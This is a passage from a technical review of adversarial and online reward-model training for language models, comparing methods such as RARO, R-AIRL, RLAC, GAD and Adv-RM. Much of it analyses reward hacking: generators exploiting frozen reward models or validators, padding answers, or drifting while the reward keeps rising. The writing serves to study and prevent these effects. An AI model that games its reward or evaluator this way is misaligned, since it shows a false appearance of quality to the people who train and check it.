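The reward model also has an incentive to declare ties. A random guess scores 0.5 on average and a tie scores 0.55, so declaring a tie is better unless the model has more than a 55% chance of being right. In the full method, about 70% of verdicts were ties after roughly 150 training steps. If the other verdicts favoured each side equally often, the variance of the generator's reward would be about 0.08, compared with 0.25 if every verdict were a coin flip.

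Ties also have a drawback, because a wrong answer that ties gets the same reward as a correct one that ties. The finished generator solved only 41% of the test problems, so unless it did much better on the training problems, many of the ties involved wrong answers. This may be part of the reason RARO stayed almost ten points behind training with an answer-checking program.

In another version, the reward model received one answer at a time and labelled it as reference or generated. With no second answer to compare, it would often have to solve the problem itself. The generator's reward varied much more during training, and accuracy fell to 36.9%. Cai and colleagues define this version without a tie option too. It scored only 1.7 points below the version that lacked just the tie option, so the final scores don't show that comparison helps by itself.

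The clearest failure came from removing the reward model's reasoning, so that it had to give its verdict immediately. It then declared a tie every time, whatever the quality of the answers. The reward table suggests how this can happen:

1. Without reasoning, the reward model can't identify the reference answer more than 55% of the time.
2. Ties therefore earn it more than guesses, and training makes them more frequent until it gives no other verdict.
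3. Every generated answer now earns 0.6. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so all the differences are zero and the generator stops learning.
4. The reward model can't recover easily, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen verdicts that still appear in its samples.

Both reward curves would then be flat, at 0.6 and 0.55, in a useless equilibrium. The tie option reduces noise when the reward model is competent but allows this collapse when it isn't.

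### Forgetting old outputs

Without the replay buffer, the reward model's own reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. Eventually the model output only ties, and progress stopped. Cai and colleagues attribute the swings to cycling. Once the generator drops a trick that no longer works, examples of it disappear from the training batches. The reward model gradually loses the ability to recognise the trick, and answers that use it start to receive high rewards again.

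The earlier example with outputs A, B and C shows how a buffer interrupts this. Suppose the generator has switched from producing only A to only B. If the reward model retrains only on current outputs, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.23, so returning to A gains 0.77. If half of the generated examples come from a buffer full of A, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.38, so returning to A gains only about 0.12. C scores 1.00 in both cases, so with the buffer, moving to C gains about 0.62, much more than returning to A.

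A buffer can also bias the reward model's scores. Suppose the generator now matches the reference distribution exactly, but half of the generated examples in the buffer come from early in training, when 80% of its outputs were C. The best reward model then gives A 0.63, B 0.60 and C 0.29. These scores push the generator away from C, although it now produces C as often as it should. Keeping only recent outputs reduces this bias but allows older tricks to return. RARO stores everything, while a related method described below keeps the last 50 batches. Neither study compares buffer sizes.

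RARO wasn't stable on every task, even with all its parts. Cai and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter version to write poems, using about 40,000 published poems as references. Both reward curves and the validation score oscillated, though the validation score rose overall. GPT-5 preferred the finished generator's poem to the human one 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a fine-tuned model. The task itself may cause the oscillation. In mathematics, a correct answer matches its reference, so the comparison can settle into a tie, but two good poems always differ. Cai and colleagues note that the reward model may prefer very different poems at different stages of training.

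On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, RARO's accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter model rose and then fell during training. It did the same when an exact answer checker replaced the reward model, so adversarial training probably didn't cause the decline.

### Rewarding style instead of quality

The usual labels in adversarial training record where a text came from, which is only indirectly related to how good it is. Suppose all the reference solutions to a set of problems are correct and half of the generated ones are. If the reward model scored solutions using only their correctness, it would give the generator's correct solutions 0.67 and its wrong ones 0, which is a useful reward. But reference solutions also differ from generated ones in length, wording and layout. If these features reveal the source perfectly, the best reward model gives every generated solution 0, correct or not. If they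 reveal it only partly, the generator can raise its reward by copying the style of the reference solutions.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) addressed this by changing the labels. Their method, R-AIRL (Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning), compares each generated solution's final answer with the reference solution's.

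| Text | Label by source | Label in R-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 1 | 1 |
| Reference solution with an inserted error | Not used | 0 |
| Generated solution, same final answer | 0 | 1 |
| Generated solution, different final answer | 0 | 0 |

Both styles now appear under both labels, so style alone no longer predicts the label. For arithmetic problems, the inserted errors include changed numbers and flipped operators.

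The new labels also change what a high score means. The limit of 1/2 on a perfect reward model's average score assumes that every generated output has label 0. In R-AIRL, if a generator always reached the right answer, all its outputs would have label 1, so a well-trained reward model could give them an average score close to 1. This explanation doesn't apply to the top curve in the GAPO paper, because GAPO gives every generated response label 0.

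Fanconi and colleagues compared two kinds of labels by training Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with human-written solutions. The generator solved 31% of the test problems with labels based only on source and 56% with answer-based labels. The chance that the reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one rose from 62% to 77%. Adding reference solutions with inserted errors raised this chance to as much as 85%, but the generator's accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%.

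The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 with source labels to 0.47 with answer-based labels, and to 0.54 with all the inserted errors. The correlation between reward and correct formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11 over the full set of changes. Together with the 25-point gain in accuracy, these changes in correlation are strong evidence that the reward model had learned a good deal about presentation from the source labels.

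However, the remedy adds information that ordinary adversarial training doesn't have. On arithmetic problems, comparing final answers amounts to using an answer key. Fanconi and colleagues don't count this as an external verifier, since the answers come from the reference solutions, but it serves much the same purpose. The comparison wouldn't work for poems or product descriptions, where a good output doesn't have to match the reference.

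### Extra updates, clipping and detailed rewards

R-AIRL stabilises training in three other ways. It keeps a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches, updates the reward model three times for each generator update, and clips rewards to fixed limits. Of these, Fanconi and colleagues tested only clipping, by training Llama3.2-3B on GSM8K with different limits.

| Limits on the reward | Accuracy |
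|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% |
| −1 to 1 | 57% |
| −3 to 3 | 54% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% |
| −10 to 10 | 52% |
| None | 58% |

Clipping made no consistent difference, but the last two rows give a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. The reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, so limits of ±10 affect only scores below 0.00005 or above 0.99995. Unless the reward model is extremely confident, a run with these limits should be almost identical to one without any, yet their results differ by six points. Sampling error in the test set is only about two points in each direction, so much of the gap probably comes from chance during training. This is another reason to be careful with differences of two or three points between single runs.

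All of these runs kept the replay buffer and the extra reward-model updates, so they don't show whether either is necessary or whether clipping would matter without them.

The number of scored positions had a much larger effect in some cases. Fanconi and colleagues trained the reward model to score only the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

| Generator | Fine-tuning only | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token |
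|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% |

R-AIRL averages scores over the whole solution before updating the generator. Every token then receives the same credit, so the generator gains little from more detailed scores. Detailed scores also add errors that harm the generator, because a wrong solution often begins with correct steps, and training on every token labels those steps 0 as well.

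The reward model in the worst run was still useful for choosing among solutions. When Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem from that run's generator and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 55.7%. The reward model ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones about 71% of the time, compared with 70% in the successful last-token run. But its scores were much further from the true probabilities of being correct. A reward model can apparently rank finished solutions reasonably well and still be a poor reward for training.

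### When to retrain the reward model

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* trains a generator to accompany a melody with chords in real time, without access to upcoming notes. Several frozen reward models score how well the chords fit the melody. Training on these scores encourages the generator to repeat a few safe chords, so the researchers added an online reward model that compares the chord sequences, without the melody, with those in existing songs.

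For the first 200 generator updates, the reward model was updated once every five generator updates. After that, it was updated only when the mean of its reward, $-\log(1-D)$, over the last three generator updates was above 1.0.

The theory helps to explain this threshold. For a perfect reward model trained on equal numbers of reference and generated examples, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log(1-D^*(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\log\Big(1+\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big)\Big] \le \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

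The inequality holds for the same reason as the earlier limit on $D$. An average above 1.0 therefore means the reward model is no longer close to the best one for the generator's current outputs. The rule retrains the reward model only when it has clearly fallen behind, which reduces the risk that it becomes too good for the generator to learn from.

The rule could also make the curve level off near 1.0 simply because the researchers chose that threshold. Retraining tends to lower the reward when it is above 1.0, while the generator can raise it against a fixed reward model when it is below.

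The reward model updated only 27 times over the last 800 generator updates, or about once every 30 generator updates. The researchers didn't test training without the rule, or with the reward model frozen after the first phase, so it is unclear how much those 27 updates helped.

An ablation removed the online reward model from training, with three seeds for each version. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct chord patterns. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

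| Version | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unseen dataset | Diversity, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning (one run) | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Without the online reward model | 0.477 ± 0.001 | 20.9 ± 1.1 | 0.445 ± 0.002 | 8.1 ± 0.4 |
| With the online reward model | 0.497 ± 0.017 | 25.5 ± 1.5 | 0.470 ± 0.014 | 11.1 ± 0.3 |
| Original chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

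The online reward model restored much of the lost diversity. The gain was more than four standard errors on the test songs and even larger on the unseen dataset. The online model didn't reduce harmony on average, but harmony varied much more between seeds, although three seeds are too few to measure that variation reliably. The diversity measure also isn't fully independent of the reward models, because it uses part of one of the frozen ones to compare chord sequences.

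Both versions had a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, so these weren't enough to preserve diversity by themselves at the strengths used. The result also held with GRPO instead of PPO. Adding the online reward model raised diversity on the test songs from 16.9 to 26.6, though this comparison appears to rest on single runs.

Two other changes show the limits of the online reward. Doubling its weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and didn't increase diversity. Removing hand-written penalties for invalid sequences, silence, early stopping and repetition led the generator to produce invalid chord sequences. A classifier should recognise these easily, but the online reward, $-\log(1-D)$, can't fall below zero. An obvious fake therefore gets no online reward but no penalty either, and a high score from the frozen reward models could outweigh the missing online reward. Restoring only the penalty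 for invalid sequences made the outputs valid again.

The researchers also gave the online reward model the melody as input. Diversity fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. They suggest that the extra information helped the reward model memorise the training songs, a problem that BigGAN's reward model also had with its training images.

### Checking the reward model's claims

*RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reward model's score with a claim that an outside tool, called a validator, can check. The reward model reads an output and points to one probable error, such as a false statement in a biography or a test that a program is likely to fail. The validator then checks the claim. If the error is real, the reward model earns 1 and the generator 0, and otherwise the rewards are swapped.

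The method has no reference outputs, so the reward model isn't learning to recognise a source. Its training comes from the following game:

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\;\min_{\text{reward model}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

Here $R$ is 1 if output $a$ for prompt $s$ passes check $c$, and 0 if it fails. An output is fully correct only if it passes every check, which is the same as passing the check it is most likely to fail. A good reward model finds that check, so the validator doesn't need to run all of them. On eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-8B, RLAC used about 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for a method that checked every fact. RLAC's factual accuracy was also slightly higher (88.9% against 86.7%).

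The reward model could exploit the validator by flagging a statement that isn't in the biography. To prevent this, the validator first checks that the statement appears in the sentence the reward model cited, and only then compares it with Wikipedia.

Wu and colleagues ran ablations on eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-4B. In one version they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and in another they froze the reward model.

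| Version | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen reward model | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Full method | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Wu and colleagues write that random verdicts destabilised training, but it seems more likely that the model learned nothing, since its figures are close to those of the untrained model.

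The generator trained against a frozen reward model produced a slightly higher share of correct facts than the full method did, partly because its biographies were less informative. They contained about 3.8 fewer correct facts and 1.1 fewer incorrect ones. Someone who cared only about avoiding errors might prefer this generator. Wu and colleagues treat the higher share as superficial, which is reasonable if a biography is supposed to be informative.

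The effect of freezing is clearer in the training curves. The share of the reward model's claims that the validator rejected rose quickly to about 81% with the frozen model, but reached only about 60% by round 16 with the online one. Part of the rise could be due to the generator improving, which leaves any reward model fewer errors to find. But about 18% of facts in the finished biographies were wrong in both versions. The frozen model's claims were right about 19% of the time, roughly the rate expected from picking facts at random, compared with about 40% for the online model. This comparison is approximate, because the curves come from training and the biographies from testing.

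Wu and colleagues repeated the frozen-model test in programming, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as the generator. The reward model proposes an input, and the validator compares the program's result with a reference program's. With a frozen reward model, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. With an online reward model, it stayed above 39%. Accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen model and to 93.3% with the online one. These final scores differ by only two problems, so the fall in detected bugs is better evidence of the effect of freezing.

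The validator limits the method to tasks where someone can check individual claims. It also gives the generator something new to exploit. In the biography experiments, the same fact-checking tool supplied the verdicts and measured the results, so a generator that exploited the tool's mistakes would appear more accurate than it was. The programming results are less vulnerable to this problem because the benchmarks have their own tests.

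### Parts removed and failures seen

| Part removed | What happened | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the verdict | Every verdict became a tie and learning stopped | Cai and colleagues |
| Comparison with a reference answer | The generator's reward became much noisier | Cai and colleagues |
| Tie option | Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6%, about one standard error | Cai and colleagues |
| Replay buffer | Rewards swung severely, then every verdict became a tie | Cai and colleagues |
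| Shared weights | Accuracy fell by 1.9 points, within the range of chance | Cai and colleagues |
| Answer-based labels | Rewards tracked correctness poorly and accuracy was 31% instead of 56% | Fanconi and colleagues |
| Reward clipping | No consistent effect | Fanconi and colleagues |
| Online reward model | The generator used fewer distinct chord patterns | *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* |
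| Hand-written penalties | The generator produced invalid chord sequences | *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* |
| Reliable validator | The generator didn't improve | Wu and colleagues |
| Reward-model updates | The reward model found fewer real errors, and biographies contained fewer correct facts | Wu and colleagues |

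## Runs checked against an outside measure

The most complete record of a reward model's score, its accuracy and an outside measure comes from stock-market simulation. In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against an online reward model. The generator's outputs became more realistic for 15 to 20 training steps and then less realistic, while the reward kept rising.

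### Simulating a stock exchange

A stock exchange's limit order book is its list of unfilled orders to buy and sell. Every new order, cancellation or trade produces a time-stamped message, which the exchange's software uses to update the book. The generator takes 500 consecutive messages about Google's stock and generates the next 500 one token at a time, like a language model. It is meant to produce message streams with the same statistical properties as real trading.

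The generator has 78.5 million parameters and had already trained on about 48 billion tokens of real messages. Its errors built up as it wrote, and by the end of 500 messages its divergence from real data was 3.1 times as large as at the beginning.

The reward model is trained from scratch to score real sequences above generated ones, using a Wasserstein objective with an R1 penalty. It consists of five networks. The reward is their mean score minus the standard deviation, so a sequence gets a lower reward when their scores vary more.

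Gradients can't pass through the exchange software, so Bismuth and colleagues updated the generator with evolution strategies. At each step, they made 16 slightly altered copies of the generator, in eight pairs with opposite changes. Each copy continued the same 128 real sequences, and the update moved the generator towards the changes that scored higher. A KL penalty limited how far the generator could move.

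The outside measure comes from LOB-Bench, a benchmark that compares real and generated sequences on 21 statistics. These include the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) and the time between messages. For each statistic, the benchmark calculates the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions. The average of these distances, WS-21, is lower for more realistic generators.

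### How realism rose and fell

Bismuth and colleagues first ran a pilot with three seeds for 50 steps each. They measured the reward model's accuracy by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen real sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen generated one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Stage of the pilot | AUC | WS-21 error compared with the start |
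|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.62 | No change |
| Steps 15 to 20 | Falling | 16.4% to 21.7% lower |
| Steps 20 to 25 | 0.51 | Beginning to rise |
| Later steps, up to 50 | Back up to 0.64 | At step 50, 25.4% higher in one run and near the starting level in the other two |

For the first 15 to 20 steps, the reward model's accuracy fell because the generator was removing flaws that the reward model could detect. Realism then declined even though the generator's rewards kept rising.

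The AUC would have given a slightly late warning, since it reached its lowest point at steps 20 to 25, while realism peaked at steps 15 to 20.

### Why chance-level accuracy did not last

At the ideal equilibrium, the reward model's accuracy is at chance. In the pilot, its AUC came close to chance while the WS-21 error was still about four-fifths of its original size. Even a perfect generator would have a WS-21 above zero because of sampling error, but the rest of the run is hard to reconcile with an equilibrium. The generator raised its reward by moving to less realistic outputs, and the reward model then learned to recognise them.

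The reward model's loss of accuracy also helps to explain the turn. While the reward model could recognise generated sequences, raising the score often meant fixing a real flaw. Once its accuracy was near chance, the remaining differences between scores came largely from its errors, so raising the score no longer tended to make the sequences more realistic.

The training method converts scores to ranks within each context, and the ranks are the same whether the scores differ greatly or hardly at all. It then applies the update with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients. The generator can therefore keep changing at nearly full speed after the useful information has run out.

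Bismuth and colleagues also report the reward model's cross-entropy, the average loss of its real-or-generated predictions. It peaked near 0.80, when the AUC was close to chance. A reward model that always outputs 1/2 has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so this one was making confident but wrong predictions about many sequences rather than staying neutral between real and generated.

The R1 penalty did not prevent the decline, but it guarantees convergence only locally. The path resembles that of the two-number game, where the generator overshoots the right answer. The pilot ended at step 50, so it doesn't show whether the recovered reward model would eventually have brought the generator back, as in a cycle.

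### Choosing a checkpoint

The last checkpoint was often bad, so Bismuth and colleagues used WS-21 to choose an earlier one. In the main experiment, they trained ten seeds for 30 steps and scored a checkpoint every two steps on data from the training period. The best checkpoints came from steps 10 to 20, with a median of 16. They then tested each chosen checkpoint once on 4,096 sequences from January and February 2026 that they had not used for training or selection.

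The separate test matters because choosing the best of several noisy results exaggerates the gain. If 15 checkpoints were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring one would look about 1.7 points better than it was. In the pilot, the average improvement fell from 19.4% on the selection data to 17.5% on the test data.

| Version | Change in WS-21 error on the test data |
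|---|---|
| Adversarial training with evolution strategies, mean of ten seeds | −17.6% |
| Adversarial training with GRPO, mean of ten seeds | −16.0% |
| Best of eight random changes to the generator | +5.3% |
| More ordinary pretraining | +0.5% |

The ten runs in the first row, each with a different seed, improved by between 11.3% and 23.9%. The best run gained about twice as much as the worst, even though they shared a design and each used its best checkpoint. As with image GANs, one run of each is not enough to compare two reward models.

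The third row is a check on whether the selection procedure could produce the gain by luck. Bismuth and colleagues made random changes to the original generator, as large as the changes made by training, and selected the best version by the same procedure. That version was worse than the original. For the last row, they continued ordinary pretraining with as much computation as one full adversarial run. This made no clear difference, so neither extra data nor extra computation explains the improvement.

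Replacing evolution strategies with GRPO gave a similar result, which suggests the gain depends mainly on the reward model. But the GRPO runs were less predictable, with sharp changes in realism from one step to the next. On another outside measure, divergence from real data at the end of 500 messages, evolution strategies achieved an 11.3% reduction and GRPO only 1.0%.

The WS-21 average improved even though the error in the spread grew by 34%. The reward model receives the messages but not the order book, so it can detect an unrealistic spread only indirectly.

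### What the reward model reads

Bismuth and colleagues also trained three seeds with each of three kinds of input to the reward model: the messages themselves, hand-designed summaries of market activity, and reused features that the original generator computed from the messages. The figures are for selected checkpoints on the test data.

| Reward model's input | Mean change in WS-21 error | Range over three seeds |
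|---|---|---|
| Messages | −17.5% | −15.7% to −19.7% |
| Hand-designed summaries | −8.5% | −2.4% to −11.6% |
| Generator's own features | −21.4% | −11.5% to −28.2% |

The last row has the best average but comes from the least trustworthy reward. During training, the reward and the outside error rose together (correlation 0.5 to 0.8), and two of the three runs lost all their gains. Selecting checkpoints by WS-21 hid the problem because the selected checkpoints came from before the decline. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest reward would probably have picked one of the worst.

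A likely reason is that these features contain only what the generator had learned to represent. If the generator makes an error because its features leave out some information, a reward model that uses the same features may fail to detect the error.

The message-based reward model did better than the one with hand-designed summaries in every run, probably because it could detect flaws that the summaries left out. But Bismuth and colleagues gave it no absolute prices, absolute times or order numbers, which could have identified generated sequences without showing that they were unrealistic.

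Text has more clues of this kind, such as length and layout, and Damani and colleagues warn that a reward model relying on them can destabilise training. In bug fixing, they removed the generator's reasoning before passing its program to the reward model. In story writing, another language model wrote compressed descriptions of the stories for the reward model to read. Both studies support removing irrelevant clues about the source, but in text it is harder to decide which clues are irrelevant.

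### Over-optimising a frozen reward model

Researchers had already seen quality rise and then fall with frozen reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained generators against smaller reward models that had learned from the gold model's labels. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

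If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the gold score in their reinforcement learning runs roughly followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, $\alpha$ measures how useful the reward model is at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly it becomes misleading. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The gain falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

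A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at any given KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping. If its strength was badly chosen, the score could level off well before or well after the point where the generator was at its best.

A reward model's accuracy before training also poorly predicts how well it will work as a reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story generators against frozen reward models that compare two stories, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict while others answered immediately. The reasoning models were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the models that answered immediately produced the better generator in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning reward model, the generator's rating from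 a larger outside judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. That judge agrees with the Reddit votes it learned from about 79% of the time, so its ratings only approximate human preferences.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what would happen if developers retrained the reward model on fresh judgements. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and the formula starts afresh in each round, the gain is

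$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Retraining would therefore add $\beta d\log k$. This estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it and note that it must fail once the rounds are too short. It also assumes that retraining uses new judgements of quality, whereas the market reward model was trained only on which sequences were real. Realism fell even though that model was updated throughout training.

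### Online and frozen reward models compared

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly. Its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a smaller language model, the generator, to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its written answers alone. The reward model learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the generator's answer to the same prompt. Both models train for one epoch (a pass through the data) of warm-up, then two of adversarial training.

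For the frozen version, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned the generator for one epoch, trained the reward model on the generator's answers for two epochs, and then froze the reward model. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the generator was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. The reward model had probably been trained on few generated answers that long, so it had little chance to learn to penalise them. With the online reward model, the answers did not grow in this way.

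Chi and colleagues describe the online version as stable for thousands of steps, but their full schedule has about 2,400 steps. A third of those are warm-up, so the adversarial part lasted about 1,600. They compare the online and frozen versions by response length and don't report quality scores for the frozen one.

They also chose each reported checkpoint for its high GPT-4o score and acceptable length, so their main results wouldn't show a late decline. On the main test set, the chosen generators still wrote answers 11% to 36% longer than before training. This could have inflated their scores, because GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail. But human raters also preferred GAD in most comparisons, so length is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

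In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) found a clearer failure in mathematics. Their reward model scores an answer using a reference solution. When they froze the model, the reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark collapsed at around step 120. When they updated it during training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The figures below are average accuracies over five benchmarks.

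| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based answer checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Online reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Hong and colleagues report 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but the five individual scores average 29.2%, so the collapse was worse than they state. The online run's reward of 0.5 is unrelated to the adversarial equilibrium value of 1/2, because this reward model estimates whether an answer is correct, not where it came from.

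The online reward model's training examples are also unusually reliable. The positive examples are generated answers that the rule-based checker accepts, and 96% of the answers it accepts are correct. The negative examples are versions that another model has altered to introduce an error. The online reward model beat the checker alone by only half a point, so the experiment shows that updating the reward model can prevent a collapse, but not that the updates add much to a good checker.

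Updating a reward model can do harm if the new labels are wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes simulated environments in which the observed reward includes a bonus for undesirable behaviour. A reward model that kept training on this signal would learn to reward that behaviour, so the researchers froze it after an initial period. In one of ten seeds in one environment, the generator still exploited errors in the frozen reward model, and the generator's true performance collapsed.

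In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model evaluator answered questions about each solution, and its answers determined the reward. Late in training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Including the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for 1% of prompts prevented the drop in accuracy. Stopping training early also avoided it, but left the evaluator just as easy to exploit.

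The source labels in adversarial training are always accurate and help suppress tricks such as very long answers, but they do little against a flaw that generated and reference outputs share.

### From market messages to language

The market study's rise and fall may also occur in language models, but its warning sign will probably look different. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) repeated GAD with generators of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using three seeds for each. In one run, it measured how often the reward model scored GPT-5-Chat's answer above the generator's. This is almost the same as AUC, except that both answers respond to the same prompt.

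The reward model's accuracy averaged 89% over 748 updates, compared with an initial AUC of 0.62 in the market study. Accuracy fell below 50% six times, to a minimum of 41%, but did not settle there. A developer who planned to stop training once accuracy settled near chance would have continued to the end of the run.

The generator could still learn from a reward model that usually beat it, because some of its answers scored higher than others. Three outside judges gave GAD average scores 0.1 to 2.4 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing half of each reward-model batch with recent past examples from a replay buffer added another 1.0 to 2.0 points and reduced the dips from six to one. Scores were higher with the replay buffer in all 24 comparisons across generators, judges and test sets. Ma and colleagues caution that these comparisons overlap, but the comparisons are still stronger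 evidence for a replay buffer than the single runs in the RARO ablations.

The balance between the two models also seems harder to set up for language. The market reward model started from scratch, but when Chi and colleagues removed the reward model's warm-up, GAD's score on the main test set fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, instead of one of equal size, lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8. Raychev and colleagues, however, found that making frozen reward models larger kept helping even past the generator's size, when the reward models answered immediately. Extra capacity may be less useful in online training if it helps the reward model detect generated text without helping it score quality.

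Generator size alone may matter less. Gao and colleagues found that generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, although they tested only those two sizes and used frozen reward models. The number of training steps before the gold score peaks is unlikely to carry over from one run to another, because it depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and how quickly the reward model learns.

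Selecting checkpoints by an outside measure should also work for language models, but a good measure is harder to find. Market simulation aims to match real data, and LOB-Bench can measure the match on thousands of sequences with little compute. A language model's output has to satisfy people, and researchers often use another language model to judge it in their place, which the generator may learn to exploit. Damani and colleagues reduced this risk in story writing by training with one judge and testing with a stronger one that received different instructions.

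The random-change control would also need repeating. Bismuth and colleagues cite research suggesting that in models above about 1.5 billion parameters, unlike in their own, many small random changes to the weights improve individual metrics. Choosing the best of several such changes might therefore produce a gain in a large language model without any adversarial training.

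## Reward models retrained in rounds on adversarial examples

Developers can also train the reward model against a generator before the main training run. They train this generator, called the attacker, to produce poor outputs that the reward model scores too highly. They add those outputs to the reward model's training data as negative examples, retrain the reward model, and train a new attacker against it. After a few rounds, they discard the attacker, freeze the reward model, and train an ordinary generator on its scores.

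| | Continuous adversarial training | Retraining in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| What the generator looks for | Outputs that score high | Poor outputs that score high |
| Negative examples | Everything the generator produces | Outputs that the reward model probably overrates |
| What the developer keeps | The generator | The reward model |
| Convergence | The reward model can't tell generated outputs from reference outputs | The attacker can't find overrated outputs |

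At the ideal equilibrium of continuous training, the reward model's accuracy is 50%. When developers retrain the reward model in rounds, that accuracy would make it useless, because an ordinary generator still has to learn from it.

Some methods fall between the two designs. APRM trains both models continuously, but its generator tries to write plausible errors. Adversarial Preference Optimization (Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is an early min-max method for language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an alternating game in which the reward model adapts to the language model's latest outputs. This doesn't require new human judgements at every step. The aim is still to train the generator, so the method is closer to a GAN than to a search for flaws in the reward model.

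### How Adv-RM finds overrated outputs

An attacker needs some way to recognise a poor output, and asking people about every attempt would be expensive. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model instead. Their method, Adv-RM, searches for responses that the target reward model, $R_1$, scores highly and the second one, $R_2$, scores very low. After rescaling both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they gave the attacker this reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$:

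$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average $R_1$ score of the starting model's responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that a response below the threshold always receives a lower reward than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 8, 10 and 12 in different trials, so lowering $R_2$ increases the attacker's reward far more than raising $R_1$ further does.

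Three invented responses show what the large $\lambda$ does. The threshold is 0 and $\lambda$ is 10.

| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Difference | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, and only the target overrates it | 1 | −1 | 2 | 11 |
| Good, and the target likes it more | 3 | 1 | 2 | −7 |
| Poor, and both models overrate it | 3 | 3 | 0 | −27 |

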